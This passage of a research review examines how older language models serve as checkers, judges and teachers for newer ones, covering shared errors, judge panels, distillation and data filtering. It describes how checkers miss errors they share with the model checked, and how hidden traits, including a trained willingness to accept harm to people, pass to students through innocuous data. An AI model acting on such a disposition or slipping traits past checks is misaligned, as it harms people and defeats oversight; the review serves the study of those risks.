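Goel and colleagues also studied *weak-to-strong* training, in which a smaller, weaker model (the supervisor) labels examples and a larger one (the student) learns from the labels. They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. For comparison, they also trained a copy of each student on the true answers.

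| Which was right: the supervisor or the copy trained on true answers? | Student trained by the supervisor was right |
|---|---|
| Only the supervisor | 42.2% |
| Only the copy trained on true answers | 71.9% |

The students often avoided their supervisor's mistakes, and they also got some questions right that the copy trained on true answers got wrong. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of the 42%, so Goel and colleagues go too far in concluding that it can only reflect knowledge passed on by the supervisor. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, a second copy of an image classifier was right on about 24% of the first copy's errors without learning anything from a weaker model. Training each student twice on the true answers would show how much of the 42% is due to chance.

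The paper's averages also give an estimate of coverage. The copies trained on true answers scored 86.3%, and on 89.2% of questions either the copy or the supervisor was right. The supervisor was therefore right on about 21% of the questions the copy missed (2.9 of 13.7 percentage points). With independent errors, coverage would have been 79%, the supervisors' average accuracy. The models in each pair differ in size, not release date, but the results show that a weaker model may correctly answer few of the questions a stronger one misses. Students gained more from supervisors less similar to them, although the link was much weaker after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

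### When both models accept a false claim

Gorbett and colleagues focused on errors that comparing two models can't expose. They call it *false agreement* when both models accept the same false claim. Their models judged fixed lists of claims rather than each other's output, so the results don't reflect any tendency to favour familiar writing.

Their *consistency floor* can prove, without an answer key, that two models sometimes accept the same false claim. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they share an error. The floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

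In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as agreement on a correct answer. The paper proves that no method can guarantee a higher floor from the unlabelled verdicts alone.

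After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their text answers, depending on the dataset. A developer could measure the floor as a low-effort first test of an older and a newer model. But a low floor is not reassuring, because a model that answers consistently can be wrong without contradicting itself.

The same study tested whether a checker from another family helps. It used classifiers that label claims as true or false based on each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

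The formula for the shared error rate explains why a lower correlation made so little difference. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors correlate at 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both, of which 4 percentage points are due to chance and 5.8 to the correlation. An equally accurate checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce the total to 8.2%. But older checkers usually accept more false claims. If this one accepts 25% instead of 20%, the total is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is gone.

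In the actual data, the correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement. The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing the right model mattered far more than choosing one from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false agreement from both models' internal activity, but classifiers trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better at this task.

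### Nine judges and about two votes

Several checkers might make up for the weaknesses of one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In two of the three main tests, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

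Kohli summarised the overlap in the judges' errors with a formula from survey statistics. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ:

effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the first test the correlation ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 2.0, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

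| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped. Even methods that used the correct answers to set the weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy Kohli calculated for independent judges.

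Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and a model was marked wrong even if it sided with a large minority. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli adjusted for human disagreement, which explained 7% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer adjustment. But sentences that are hard for models don't always divide people, so the adjustment may have missed some of the effect of difficulty.

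The judges in these three tests also answered the questions themselves instead of checking another model's work. In a further test, they chose the better of two responses, and the result was similar, at 2.0 effective votes. The study covers different model families, not successive generations. If older models' errors correlate with the panel's at a similar rate, adding those models to the panel would provide almost no new information.

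### Reviews by a second model

Reviewing a document or a program is more open-ended than grading an answer, because the checker has to find the errors as well as recognise them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The reviewers were Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, GPT-5.4, and two Gemini 2.5 models.

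One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%). The mixed pair may have done better because of GPT-5.4's ability rather than the mix of models. On the 29 documents with usable results for both the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

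The scoring may also have put Opus at a disadvantage. The documents were in Korean, and the scoring program compared keywords in each review with Korean descriptions of the errors. In the run used for the main comparison, 20 of Opus's 30 reviews were in English. Also, Opus planted the errors on request, so the test doesn't show whether it overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally.

Reviewers other than Opus produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. Some may have been real defects already in the documents. A keyword search attributed 187 of the findings (9.4%) to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of these the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. An older checker risks making this mistake because a newer model may mention software released after the older model's training data ends.

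Working software teams also use several models to review code. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed 18 items that one team had given to two to four models each. People had checked the findings and confirmed 154 problems, of which 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model. Stone interprets this as evidence that model families have different blind spots.

Chance could explain much of that figure. The team never gave the same code to one model twice, so the records can't show how many new problems a second attempt would have found. In Song's data, rerunning the same model turned up different errors. Two sessions of Opus shared on average only 52% of the errors that either one found. The overlap between an Opus session and a session of another model was lower, at 37% to 46%.

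### Older checkers and newer answers

Few studies come close to testing an older checker on a newer model's output. Stone's records cover several successive versions, but the paper calls the evidence on version changes "weak and confounded". GPT-5.4 found 58.1% of the confirmed problems in the code it reviewed, and GPT-5.5 found 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.1%, Opus 4.7 found 46.9%, and Opus 4.8 found 64.3%. Successive versions reviewed different code, so these differences may have little to do with the models. The figures also don't measure whether an older version catches its successor's mistakes.

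Song's experiment happens to include older checkers, since both Gemini 2.5 models came out before Claude Opus 4.6. When reviewers saw only the document, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 29% of the planted errors on average, Opus found 27%, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash found 24%, and the much newer GPT-5.4 found 40%. So an older model from another developer can do about as well as the newer model checking itself, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age because the developer changed too.

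Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison by release date in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, although the older element was the judge's training data. They trained judges on answers from older models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and tested them on answers from newer ones, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer by the same model to the same question, and had to choose the right one regardless of their order.

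The researchers tested judges on competition mathematics, using three underlying models and three training methods. In all nine combinations, judges trained on older answers did worse on newer answers than on older ones. Judges trained on newer answers always did better on those answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

Judges seem to learn to recognise the kinds of mistakes in their training examples. In eight of the study's nine combinations, judges trained on newer answers did worse on older answers than on newer ones. If the difficulty of newer answers were the main reason for the drop in performance, these judges should have done better on the older ones. Their drop was smaller than that of judges trained on older answers and tested on newer ones, so difficulty may still play some part.

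The advice for developers is to update the judge with each release. In two of the three models tested, further training on newer answers made an old judge almost as good as one trained only on those answers. But the judges in each comparison were built on the same underlying model, so the study doesn't show how a judge built on an older model would perform. The models that wrote the newer answers were also more accurate, and some were much larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from that of ability.

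Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both solvers and checkers. One of them, Qwen2.5 72B, detected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B, which belongs to the next generation of its own family. Both figures come from the same set of problems, each of which every solver had got wrong at least once, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference.

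Nearly all checkers showed the same pattern, including those from other families. Stronger solvers made fewer careless slips and contradictions. Their mistakes more often occurred early in the reasoning, and the later steps were consistent with them. GPT-4o, a more capable checker, improved the strongest solvers' results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B did.

Wrong answer keys may make the 17% somewhat too low. If a key is wrong, a correct answer can be counted as an error, and a checker that accepts it then appears to have missed an error. Wrong keys account for a larger share of a strong solver's apparent errors. Zhou and colleagues used a second grader to catch correct answers that the first had rejected, but this would not fix wrong keys.

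Even so, 17% is far below the 64% in the example, where the older model answered without seeing the newer model's work. In Sheng and Lu's data, a smaller Qwen2.5 model had solved 38% of the school mathematics problems that its successor missed. Those problems were easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an older model might detect more errors if it answers first and sees the newer model's solution only afterwards. This would also cause more false alarms, because checkers that saw the solution rarely rejected a strong solver's correct answers.

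## Distillation experiments: which errors pass from teacher to student

Developers use older models to teach newer ones as well as to check them, so an older model can influence a newer one's mistakes during training. The leaderboard surveys couldn't isolate this influence because models with a common teacher often share much else. In a distillation experiment, researchers choose the teacher and can train the same student with and without it.

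### How a wrong answer gets into the student

The classic form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, use the standard loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = (1 − α) × distance from the true answer + α × T² × distance from the teacher's probabilities

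The weight α sets how much the teacher affects the loss. The temperature T flattens both models' probabilities in the second term, so that the teacher's less likely options have more effect. At T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become about 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18.

Suppose option A is right, but the teacher gives 0.7 to option B and 0.1 to each of the others. If the student learns only from the teacher (α = 1), the loss is smallest when the student also gives B 0.7. With α = 0.7 and T = 1, the loss is smallest at a weighted average of the truth and the teacher. A then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 and B gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the student still answers B even though its training included the true answer. With α = 0.5, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.35, so the student answers A. A real student has to fit many questions at once and won't reach these exact values, but the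 teacher shifts its probabilities in the same direction.

A developer can also train the student on the teacher's written answers, which requires no access to the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher samples its answers from those probabilities, about 70% of its answers to this question will be B. If it always gives its most probable answer, every answer will be B.

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades every token. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one form as common in recent post-training, in which the grade is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. For example, if the teacher gives the right answer, A, a probability of 0.1 and a wrong answer, B, 0.7, while the student gives A 0.5 and B 0.3, then the student gets a grade of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = +0.85 for writing B and ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −1.61 for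 writing A.

According to *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), teachers on some tasks graded a wrong solution above a correct one more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size reduced the rate by only a few percentage points.

A teacher can also adopt the student's error. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), teachers finished solutions that a student had begun and got wrong. As the student's part grew longer, the share finished correctly fell from 82% to 29%, and the share ending in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. But when the researchers asked the teachers to list the errors in the student's part, between 73% and 81% of the listed errors were real, even where the teachers could seldom finish the solution correctly. The experiment didn't measure how many errors the teachers overlooked, but it suggests that an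 older model may be more useful for critiquing solutions than for grading them token by token.

### What a check on the answers leaves in

Developers who train a student on a teacher's written solutions often keep only those with a correct final answer. This filter removes the teacher's wrong answers, but it leaves the student with no examples for the questions the teacher couldn't solve. It also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Where the answer key is wrong, it keeps only solutions with the same mistake.

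The check also misses habits that don't affect the answer. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two variants of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every variant of the teacher had answered correctly, and trained students with different base models on those answers. They then gave the students management decisions in which reaching a goal might hurt someone.

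| Model | Avoided harm: harm-accepting version | Avoided harm: harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 25% | 56% |
| Student, Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 59% |
| Student, Granite 4.1 8B | 28% | 52% |

The students reproduced most of the difference between the teachers, although they were trained only on correct answers to unrelated questions. Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens after the same words. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students shrank from 28 points to 20, and the gap between the Granite students shrank from 23 to 10. Excluding the same number of random positions did not narrow the gap for Granite and hardly changed it for Qwen2.5.

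Tang and Yen created the contrast deliberately, so natural differences between teachers may have smaller effects. The transfer was also weaker from teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite students showed little sign of it. A disposition isn't an error in the usual sense, since the answer key doesn't measure it. But the experiment shows that students can pick up some of a teacher's disposition even when every answer passes the filter.

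### Planting a mistake in the teacher

Li and colleagues tested whether students learn an outright mistake from their teachers. They trained teachers to leave the last item off an eight-item list in about a fifth of their outputs. Before learning from these teachers, the students made this mistake at most once in 808 samples. The table shows how much more often they made it afterward.

| What the student learned from | Rise in the student's error rate |
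|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 19 to 23 points |
| Its own text, with a token drawn from the teacher as the target at each position | 13 to 23 points |
| Its own text, with the teacher's grades for the tokens it wrote | Under 0.05 points |

The lower two rows differ in how they measure the distance between the models' probabilities. Researchers call the measures forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With grades, which correspond to reverse KL, the student learns about a choice only when it makes that choice. Let q be the teacher's probability of making the error, p the student's, and η the size of a training step. Where the only options are the error and the correct continuation, the student's tendency to err initially changes at these rates:

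forward KL: 2η(q − p)

reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

Logit p means ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If the teacher errs 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the rates are 0.4η and 0.008η, a fifty-fold difference. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the reverse-KL update only at the point where the list should continue, and the students then adopted the error. But the formulas didn't predict the speed of learning well, because a change at one position also affects others.

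Grading delays the error but doesn't reliably block it. Three of eight Qwen3 students acquired it when Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps instead of 42. When a Qwen3 student already made the error in just 0.11% of its samples, 42 steps were enough to raise its rate to at least half the teacher's. Successive generations probably share many such rare errors, so using the older model as a grader could make them frequent in the newer one.

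The new error was also easy to miss. When the Qwen3 students always chose their most probable next token, almost all of their lists were complete. The omissions showed up only when the students chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, as deployed models often do. Many changes in Cacioli's study were also not visible in single answers.

### Copied mistakes in a better student

Agarwal and colleagues show that a student can copy its teacher's mistakes and still make fewer mistakes overall. Their models classify jets, narrow sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, by whether they came from a top quark. They trained five kinds of small student with each of six teachers, and all 30 resulting students separated the two kinds of jet better than the same kind of student trained without a teacher.

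The students also reproduced mistakes that only their own teacher made. Difficulty can't easily explain these mistakes, because the other five teachers classified the same jets correctly. The leaderboard surveys lack this kind of evidence, though here it comes from small classifiers with two possible answers, not language models.

All five students of the weakest teacher outperformed it. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the students also learned from the true labels, and that the teacher's probabilities discouraged overconfidence. An identity in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows when a student can surpass its teacher. For a question with a numerical answer, it amounts to:

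(truth − student)² = (truth − teacher)² + (teacher − student)² + 2(truth − teacher)(teacher − student)

If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the last two terms are zero and its error is exactly the teacher's. Suppose instead that the true answer is 100, the teacher answers 120 and the student answers 115. The equation becomes 225 = 400 + 25 − 200. The student's error is smaller than the teacher's because its imperfect imitation moved its answer closer to the true one.

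In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues found that students often differed considerably from their teachers, even when the students were large enough to match them exactly. Language-model students copy their teachers selectively. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled students memorised less of their training text than the same models trained without a teacher.

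Few studies count individual answers before and after distillation. *MuDD* (2026) does so for models that try to detect lies from video or audio. Distillation corrected more errors than it introduced, but the audio model got 13 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and the teacher was also wrong on eight of those. This is consistent with the student copying some of the teacher's errors, but 13 cases are too few to estimate how often that happens.

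Distillation can also make a student more similar to its teacher in ways that an accuracy test doesn't measure. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports that training a model on Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs made the two models' use of software tools more alike, raising their similarity score from 0.59 to 0.72.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a student on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

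van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher and extended it to other traits. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen2.5 7B named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians. A control student, which learned from an ordinary model's lists, named him in 0.06%. The effect was far from universal, though. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after learning from teachers that loved them, and Ministral 8B hardly changed at all.

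In these experiments, teacher and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason why this might matter. A change that makes a model favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. If a student with the same starting parameters learns to write those numbers, its parameters tend to move toward the teacher's, and it acquires the preference too. In a model with different parameters, the same numbers needn't have any connection with owls.

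Their own attempts with different base models failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. For example, Qwen students of an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and found some transfer of animal preferences from teacher to student. They counted a trial as a success if the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparable control student.

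| What teacher and student had in common | Successful trials | Median rise in preference in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Architecture, but neither starting parameters nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither architecture nor starting parameters | 14% | 2.5 points |

The success rates in all four rows were well above chance, so the effect does not require a common base model, but it is much weaker without one. The medians in the table exclude unsuccessful trials, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller than those medians.

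Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the training method used in most of these experiments. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found the effect much stronger with LoRA. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. But they found that full training can also transfer the preference with far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed the effect with full training in a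 small model.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only in a familiar context. Students that had learned a preference for wolves while training with Qwen's standard opening instruction named wolves up to 50% of the time when given that instruction, at most 13% of the time when given none, and at most 20% of the time when given one that called the model ChatGPT. The rate before training was 9%. A test that uses different instructions from those in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

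A teacher can also pass a preference to its student through paraphrases of unrelated text. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026), teachers with a preference for one animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and a filter kept only faithful paraphrases. Students trained on these paraphrases still became 19 points more likely to name dolphins when the teacher preferred dolphins, and 11 points more likely to name eagles when it preferred eagles. The effect was 4 points or less for the other three animals.

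A developer that trains each generation from scratch, as SK Telecom did with A.X K2, probably faces little risk from number lists. The risk is greater when a new release starts from its predecessor's parameters. But all these experiments concern preferences, and they don't show that a factual mistake can spread through unrelated data. Tang and Yen's results suggest that ordinary reasoning text is the more important route between generations, since it passed a disposition to students with different base models.

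### Using the older model to prevent new mistakes

Some developers distil from the older model precisely to make the newer one behave like it. Yan and colleagues wanted fewer negative flips, the questions that only the older model gets right. Their method, *focal distillation*, adds a penalty to the normal training loss whenever the new model's outputs differ from the old model's:

penalty = (α + β × old model right) × distance between the two models' outputs

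Training gives imitation of the old model a weight of α on every image and adds β on images the old model classified correctly. With α = 1 and β = 5, imitation has six times as much weight on those images as on images the old model misclassified.

Imitating only the old model's correct answers worked poorly. When Yan and colleagues trained a new model this way (α = 0, β = 1), negative flips (images the old model classified correctly and the new one did not) fell only from 6.4% to 5.3% of test images. Ordinary distillation from every image cut them to 3.9%, and the full method cut them to 2.4%. To keep the old model's successes on new images, the new model apparently has to copy its general behaviour, including some of its mistakes.

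MUSCLE, which Echterhoff and colleagues designed for language models, further trains the adapter that fits the new model to a task. It pulls the adapter towards the new model as it was before this training wherever the adapter predicts the next token in the training text correctly, but towards the older model's probabilities wherever the adapter is wrong. The older model may also be wrong about that token, in which case the new model learns the older model's mistake, and comparing the two models' answers won't expose it.

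The flip rates and error rates in the two papers can be used to calculate coverage, the share of the newer model's errors on which the older model is right. In the table, "both wrong" is the share of all test questions or images that both models get wrong.

| Update | Training | Negative flips | New model wrong | Both wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retrained | Normal | 6.4% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 21% |
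| | Focal distillation | 2.4% | 30.5% | 28.1% | 8% |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-50 | Normal | 4.9% | 25.9% | 21.0% | 19% |
| | Focal distillation | 2.9% | 26.5% | 23.6% | 11% |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2, HellaSwag | Normal | 10.3% | 27.1% | 16.8% | 38% |
| | MUSCLE | 6.1% | 20.5% | 14.4% | 30% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2, GSM8K | Normal | 5.9% | 51.8% | 45.9% | 11% |
| | MUSCLE | 4.2% | 49.3% | 45.2% | 8% |

Coverage fell in all four cases, but the consequences differ. The two models that answered 1,000 questions had 80 negative flips and 120 shared errors. If a training method repairs 40 of the negative flips and changes nothing else, the newer model has 160 errors left and coverage drops from 40% to 25%. This drop does no harm, because the 40 repaired errors no longer need catching and there are still 120 shared errors. If the method instead removes 40 negative flips and also 40 positive flips, the questions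 that only the newer model gets right, the newer model still has 200 errors, but 160 of them are now shared.

When Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with focal distillation, positive flips fell from 6.4% to 2.1%, about as much as negative flips did, and the number of shared errors grew. On Llama 2, by contrast, MUSCLE reduced shared errors as well as negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that MUSCLE's adapter may combine knowledge from the old and new models. A developer considering either method should check the number of shared errors as well as the flip rate, because the flip rate can fall whether the new model corrects mistakes or copies them from the old one.

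### When each generation teaches the next

If models learn from their predecessors' outputs over several generations, small losses can add up. Suppose one in 1,000 sentences in a model's training data concerns a rare disease, and the model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. Even if each sentence it writes has the same one-in-1,000 chance of mentioning the disease, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them does. A successor trained only on those sentences would learn nothing about the disease, and later generations couldn't recover it.

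In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later version on text generated by the version before it. The models got worse over the generations, a process the researchers called *model collapse*. Early in collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

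Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away old data. When they kept the real data and added each generation's outputs to it, the models did not collapse. They also analysed linear regression, a statistical method with easier mathematics. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last, but if the data accumulate, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error of the first generation.

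That limit applies to the average error, which may hide losses on rare inputs. Suppose the real data contain ten examples of a rare case among 10,000 texts, and four later generations each add 10,000 texts with no examples of it. The ten examples then make up one in 5,000 texts instead of one in 1,000. A model trained on the larger collection might handle the case worse than the first model did, even if its average accuracy is higher. The oldest model could therefore be the best checker for rare cases, because they were more common in its training data.

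## Data filtering experiments: gaps left by what is removed

Filtering training data also removes rare cases. If a filter discards most pages on a subject, the model may fail on questions about that subject. An older model will share this weakness only if its training data also lacked those pages.

### From web pages to training text

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots. Developers rarely publish their filters in full, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents every step behind two public training sets from Hugging Face. FineWeb is a general collection of English web text, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rated as educational.

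| Step | What the team did | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and basic rules | Took the main text from each page, blocked adult sites, and dropped repetitive text and pages not in English | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication | Kept one page from each group of near-copies within a snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | Dropped pages with signs of poor text, such as few lines ending in punctuation | 15 trillion |
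| Quality classifier | Kept pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 for educational value | 1.3 trillion |

Even deduplication can change what a model learns. When the FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting from the newest, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. In one of these, the remaining text was worse for training than the removed text and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

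Many developers also remove harmful material and test questions. The mathematics data for *EngGPT2* (2026) exclude text that shares 13 consecutive words or tokens with any of four well-known tests. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the quality classifiers that produce better training data also tend to rank test questions higher, so removing test questions matters more when a developer uses such a classifier.

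### Scores from one language model

The classifier used to filter FineWeb-Edu was trained on scores from an earlier language model, Llama 3 70B. That model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict these scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. They kept pages that scored at least 3 because this cut-off gave the best balance between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag.

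Discarding 91% of FineWeb to create FineWeb-Edu raised test scores. Models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model, and 57% on the science test ARC, compared with 46%.

Developers still use both the FineWeb-Edu data and its scoring instructions. EngGPT2, a 2026 model, trained partly on the data. The German training set in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses the same instructions and cut-off, with a newer Llama model as the scorer. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) changes the instructions only by adding the language of the page.

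Any bias in the classifier scores used to filter training data can affect several generations of models. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had Qwen2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With this and two similar classifiers, the rewriting moved between 5% and just over 7% of pages from rejected to accepted.

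Part of the problem is that Llama 3.1 70B scored pages higher than human raters did, by an average of 0.77 points on 100 pages. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Replacing the filter may not remove such a bias. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) notes that many earlier filters used Wikipedia, books and news articles as their examples of good text. A developer could switch from one of those filters to an educational classifier and still discard many of the same pages.

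### Topics, dialects and people

Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The classifier used to filter FineWeb into FineWeb-Edu favoured text about education, history and culture, and cut back text about business, law, entertainment, travel and real estate. Accordingly, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia articles, academic papers and computer programs, while the model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting general web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

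The difference on those tweets fits the counts in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to find African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, in 12 training sets. The dialect made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth as much. The counts are rough, because human annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts they checked from another set. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language.

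Filters can also differ in whose names they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. A list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The paper concludes that filters affect women most, but its two quality filters removed a larger share of the mentions of men. One removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. Two model generations trained on differently filtered data could therefore lack information about different people.

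These counts describe the data, and a model may still learn about a subject from the pages that remain. Researchers have to train models with and without the removed text to find out which abilities are lost.

### Training without a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed the 8.4% of documents in the main training stage that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B compiled the blocklist from about 24,000 biology documents, so here too an earlier model shaped the training data of later ones.

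| Test | Unfiltered model | Model with strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Weapons-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the first test, so the filter removed about two-fifths of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. On the second test, it removed the entire above-chance score. General ability hardly changed. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final training stage and put the harmless ones back. The model trained this way scored 34.0% on the first test and 44.8% on MMLU.

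If the unfiltered model were the older generation and the filtered one its successor, these scores would put only loose limits on coverage. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered model is wrong on 64.6% of questions. The questions that it gets wrong and the unfiltered model gets right must make up at least 7.6% of the test, the difference between the two scores, and at most 43.0%, the unfiltered model's total score. Coverage is therefore between 12% and 66%. O'Brien and colleagues report scores but not which questions each model missed, so their results can't narrow the range.

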